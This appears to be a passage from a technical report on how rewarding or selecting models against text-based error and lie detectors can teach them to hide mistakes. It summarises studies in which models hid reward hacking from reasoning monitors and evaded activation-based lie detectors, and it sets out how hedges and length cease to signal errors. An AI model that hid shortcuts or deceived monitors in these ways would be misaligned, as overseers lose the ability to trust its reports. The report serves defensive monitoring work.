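| All answers flagged | 24% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Unflagged errors, as a share of all answers | 8% | 1.8% | 15% | 8% |
| Precision of the flags | 50% | 16% | 29% | 71% |

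Unflagged errors make up *q*(1 − *t*) of all answers. Substituting the flag rate gives

unflagged errors = *q*(1 − *f*) + *f* − *F*.

With *f* at 15% and *F* at 17%, this is 0.85*q* − 0.02. The same flag rate is therefore consistent with anything from very few missed errors to nearly twice as many as before, depending on the error rate, which can't be determined from the flags.

Reviewers' experience could also mislead the team. Precision falls whether errors become rarer or become hidden, so reviewers would complain about false alarms in either case. Auditors could easily distinguish the two cases by checking a random sample of accepted answers. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find about 2 errors if errors had become rarer and 18 if they had become hidden.

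### Putting the detector in the reward

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and each flag subtracts 0.5. At the original flag rates, the average reward is 0.925 for a right answer and −0.30 for a wrong one. The penalty widens the gap between them from 1 to 1.225, which slightly strengthens the incentive to answer correctly. But a model can also raise its average reward for a wrong answer from −0.30 to 0 by keeping the answer and writing an explanation that the detector never flags. On questions beyond the model's ability, this is the only way to increase the reward.

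*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, often called reward hacking, means earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the same model.

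Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who tracked only the words would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

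In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But the run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

This evidence also concerned shortcuts rather than ordinary mistakes. A model that misreads a passage without noticing has no planned shortcut to leave out of its reasoning, so long or vague explanations of ordinary mistakes may be harder to train away than open discussion of a shortcut. However, a model could easily learn to omit hedges, since they are only words.

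Direct penalties sometimes work. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, reports that adding a monitor of the written reasoning to the reward improved models' behaviour as long as the optimisation was light. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a flat penalty for detected hacking on a 7-billion-parameter model. On programming tasks from outside the training data, larger penalties cut the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. That penalty seems to have relied on information about whether the model had really solved the task, which a detector that reads only explanations does not have.

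### Lie detectors in training

Experiments that train a model against a text-based detector of ordinary mistakes are hard to find. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes a closely related experiment, but its detector reads a model's internal activations. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful response and a response that contradicts the background. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest.

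The simulated labellers gave an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers then trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on the resulting preferences with two algorithms, GRPO and DPO. Under GRPO, a model generates its own responses and learns from their scores. Under DPO, it learns from fixed pairs of responses and has little chance to explore.

| Algorithm | Lies caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's responses |
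|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The middle row is worse than the incentives alone would suggest. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, an average lie earns

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*,

which is less than the truth earns whenever *t* is above one third. At 57%, an average lie earns only 0.29. The trained model could profit from lying only by producing lies that the detector caught much less often than average, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that such models evaded the detector with very high probability. A catch rate measured before training therefore says little about the catch rate afterwards.

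Models were more honest when the detector was more sensitive, when training involved less exploration, and when the penalty for drifting from the original, honest model was stronger. With GRPO, models became overwhelmingly deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. DPO, which explores less, kept the deception rate below 25% at realistic catch rates. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty brought the deception rate towards zero.

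The penalty for drifting from the original model may not help in every case. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that models trained with such a penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning no longer reflected the hacking. One possible reason is that the penalty kept the wording close to the original model's while the reward changed the model's behavior.

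Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies. Text signals reach that rate only with a great many false alarms, as happens when a rule flags every trace that contains a hedge.

The comparison with mistakes isn't exact. The labellers preferred lies by design, and the experiment used one artificial dataset. But the background information always contained the truth, so the model could have avoided the penalty by being honest. A model that doesn't know an answer lacks that option, which is a reason to expect direct pressure to work less well on mistakes than on lies.

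### Raters who dislike doubt

Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would choose. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* measured how such a reward model scored different wordings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Language models that had gone through this training used more words of certainty than of doubt, while models that had not did the opposite. The human raters whose choices the study examined were biased against hedges. They did not favor emphatic wording, since it was slightly more common in the responses they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%).

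Stated confidence shows the same pattern. Every reward model tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, and models trained on human preferences were overconfident on all five datasets. Both studies date from 2024, so current reward models may behave differently. Training for reasoning, however, makes doubt more common in traces. These opposite effects may partly explain why full traces contain so much more useful doubt than short answers do.

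Training that discourages hedges weakens a detector that relies on them, even if it removes hedges from right and wrong answers at the same rate. In *Wrong with Confidence*, flagging hedged answers as likely mistakes gave an AUROC of 0.568. If training removed the hedges from half of the hedged wrong answers and half of the hedged right answers, the AUROC would fall to 0.534, halving the detector's advantage over guessing.

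The rule that accepts any trace without hedges would degrade more. If half of the hedged traces in Pandey and colleagues' data lost their hedges, regardless of whether the answers were right, accuracy among traces without hedges would drop from 96.1% to about 84%, and the rule would accept about 560 mistakes instead of 54.

### Training models to write less

Long traces are expensive, so developers also train models to reason in fewer tokens. This puts pressure on length without targeting the content of the explanation. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three ways of doing this on three open models:

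- a fixed limit that cuts off every attempt that exceeds it
- a target length given in the prompt, with a penalty for missing it in either direction
- a reward for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem

They trained the models on competition mathematics and evaluated 15 combinations of model and method, counting three different target lengths separately.

#### Explanations that no longer match the answers

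The first test measured how much a trace helped other models predict the model's answers to similar questions. Traces became significantly less helpful in 11 of the 15 settings. The change in helpfulness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the change in how consistently the model answered and 0.46 with the change in length, so shorter text was not the main reason for the drop.

Before the training, one of the models, Olmo3-7B, predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and its traces cited glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a medium target length, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. A detector that checks which evidence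 an explanation cites would probably miss this deterioration, though repeated sampling would reveal it.

#### Influences that a monitor can still see

In the second test, the researchers added a cue to the prompt, and a monitor that read only the trace judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The monitor's score combines how well it detects real influence and how well it avoids false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

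When the cue was a user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were up to 70% shorter. When the cue was a misleading remark in a medical question, most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But the shortest target length, 512 tokens, lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

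The amount by which training shortened the traces mattered more than their final length. Olmo3-7B with the shortest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with a fixed limit, but it scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that earlier studies of length penalties disagreed. One found no consistent effect on monitoring, while another found a harmful effect in toy tasks.

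#### What happens to length as a signal

Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test whether length still predicted mistakes after the training, but the reward formulas suggest it would probably predict them less well. A fixed limit removes the longest traces, so lengths can differ less between right and wrong answers. A target length has a similar effect, since the model learns to write about the same amount whether the question is easy or hard.

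The reward for being shorter than other attempts might preserve the signal. For an attempt of length *n*, the program computes

λ = 0.5 − (*n* − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A right answer receives a bonus proportional to λ. A wrong answer receives the same amount when λ is negative, but nothing when λ is positive. Suppose the attempts at a problem range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. Shortening a right answer increases its reward all the way down to 1,000 tokens, while shortening a wrong answer stops helping at 2,000. Training therefore puts more pressure on right answers to become short, which could keep wrong answers longer on average. The direction and size of any effect would need testing on each model, because GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers was not the main source of the length signal.

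### Keeping the model with the fewest flags

Selection pressure requires no training. Suppose a team compares two versions of a model, and the detector flags 15% of right answers from each.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 60% | 50% |
| All answers flagged | 23.1% | 22.0% |
| Unflagged errors, as a share of all answers | 7.2% | 10.0% |

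A team that wants fewer flags would choose version B, which makes more mistakes and hides more of them. For small differences, the flag rate changes by about

Δ*F* ≈ (*t* − *f*)Δ*q* + *q*Δ*t*,

or 0.45Δ*q* + 0.20Δ*t* at the detector's original settings. A difference of 2 points in the error rate changes the flag rate by 0.9 points, while a difference of 10 points in the share of errors flagged changes it by 2 points. Models differ widely in how often they hedge, even within one family, so the second effect could easily be larger. Choosing among many versions makes this worse, because the version with the lowest flag rate is likely to be one whose style happens to suit the detector.

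The same problem arises with prompts. An instruction to "answer confidently" will lower the flag rate of a hedge counter without correcting anything.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can also strengthen the signal if the reward depends on whether the model's confidence was justified. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model state a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 after each answer. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

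*R* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)².

A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while one with 20% confidence loses only 0.04. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *c* = *p*, and then equals

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Unlike a penalty for hedging, this scheme gives the model more reward for expressing doubt when its answer is wrong. It requires training questions with known answers.

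Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | Signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers only | Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.60 |
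| Reward for right answers only | Separate 7-billion-parameter classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward made stated confidence, previously a useless signal, fairly good, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). The improvement carried over to new datasets, where the separate classifier did poorly. On HotpotQA, the answer's probability ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did. The researchers say this probability performed poorly because its values were far too high, but a team could correct that by fitting a probability curve. Gains were smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA and from 0.62 to 0.71 on the other datasets.

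#### Does the text become more informative too?

To test whether the text had improved apart from the stated confidence, Damani and colleagues removed that number and trained classifiers to estimate the chance of a right answer from the rest, which included a passage where the model analysed its own uncertainty. They compared these with classifiers trained on the ordinary model's output. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters made better estimates from the new model's text than from the ordinary model's, while those with 7 billion did about equally well on both.

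This is encouraging for the low-compute detectors described earlier, which are far smaller still. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of asking for an analysis. A plain hedge count might even become a worse detector, because the model was prompted to list plausible uncertainties for every answer.

Damani and colleagues also mention LACIE, a 2024 method that comes closer to putting a text detector into training. A second model rates the confidence of each response, and the reward depends on that rating.

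#### Limits of calibration rewards

The model needs a reward for correct answers as well as for calibration. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and it was perfectly calibrated because those answers were always wrong. Applying the calibration reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence prevented this, but the AUROC on HotpotQA was then only 0.53.

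Later studies found another weakness. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), stated confidences still cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share, even after training with a calibration reward. No threshold can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that the clustering lasts throughout such training, and proposes first using examples to teach the model to use the full range of values. Other later methods change the reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains the confidence separately from the answer, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence the model states during its reasoning.

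### Safeguards

#### Keep the detector out of training and selection

A team that trains its own model should reward right answers, or calibrated confidence in them, and keep the detector's score out of the reward. It also shouldn't train the model on answers just because the detector accepted them. In the original batch of 1,000 answers, the 760 accepted ones include 80 mistakes, and a model that learns to imitate those learns to make mistakes the detector doesn't flag. *Countdown-Code* supports filtering by what actually happened, because removing every example of hacking from the training data in advance kept hacking near zero throughout the later training.

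When choosing between models or prompts, the team should compare error rates on labelled answers and count the errors that each version's detector misses. If the team has to use a detector's score in training, Cundy and Gleave advise keeping a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. A second detector that uses a different signal, such as agreement between repeated samples, is better than another hedge counter with a slightly different word list.

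#### Measure missed errors after every update

Most teams use models that someone else trains, so they can't control the reward and may not know what it was. Even ordinary training can weaken a signal. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that training a model to give right answers raised its accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks but lowered the AUROC of its token probabilities on all three, by 0.014 to 0.054.

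OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Better base models can also solve more problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves less text for a detector to read. OpenAI calls its measurements imperfect, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

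After each update, the team should therefore run the new version on a private set of questions with known answers and record the error rate, the share of errors flagged and the share of right answers flagged. These three figures determine the flag rate and the number of missed errors, so the team can tell which change in the first table has occurred.

With about 320 labelled answers per version, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unflagged errors from 8% to 15% of all answers. Detecting a rise from 8% to 10% with the same chance takes about 3,200, so a team with a small test set could miss a gradual rise over several updates. Comparing each new version with the first one the team tested, as well as with the previous one, makes a gradual rise easier to notice.
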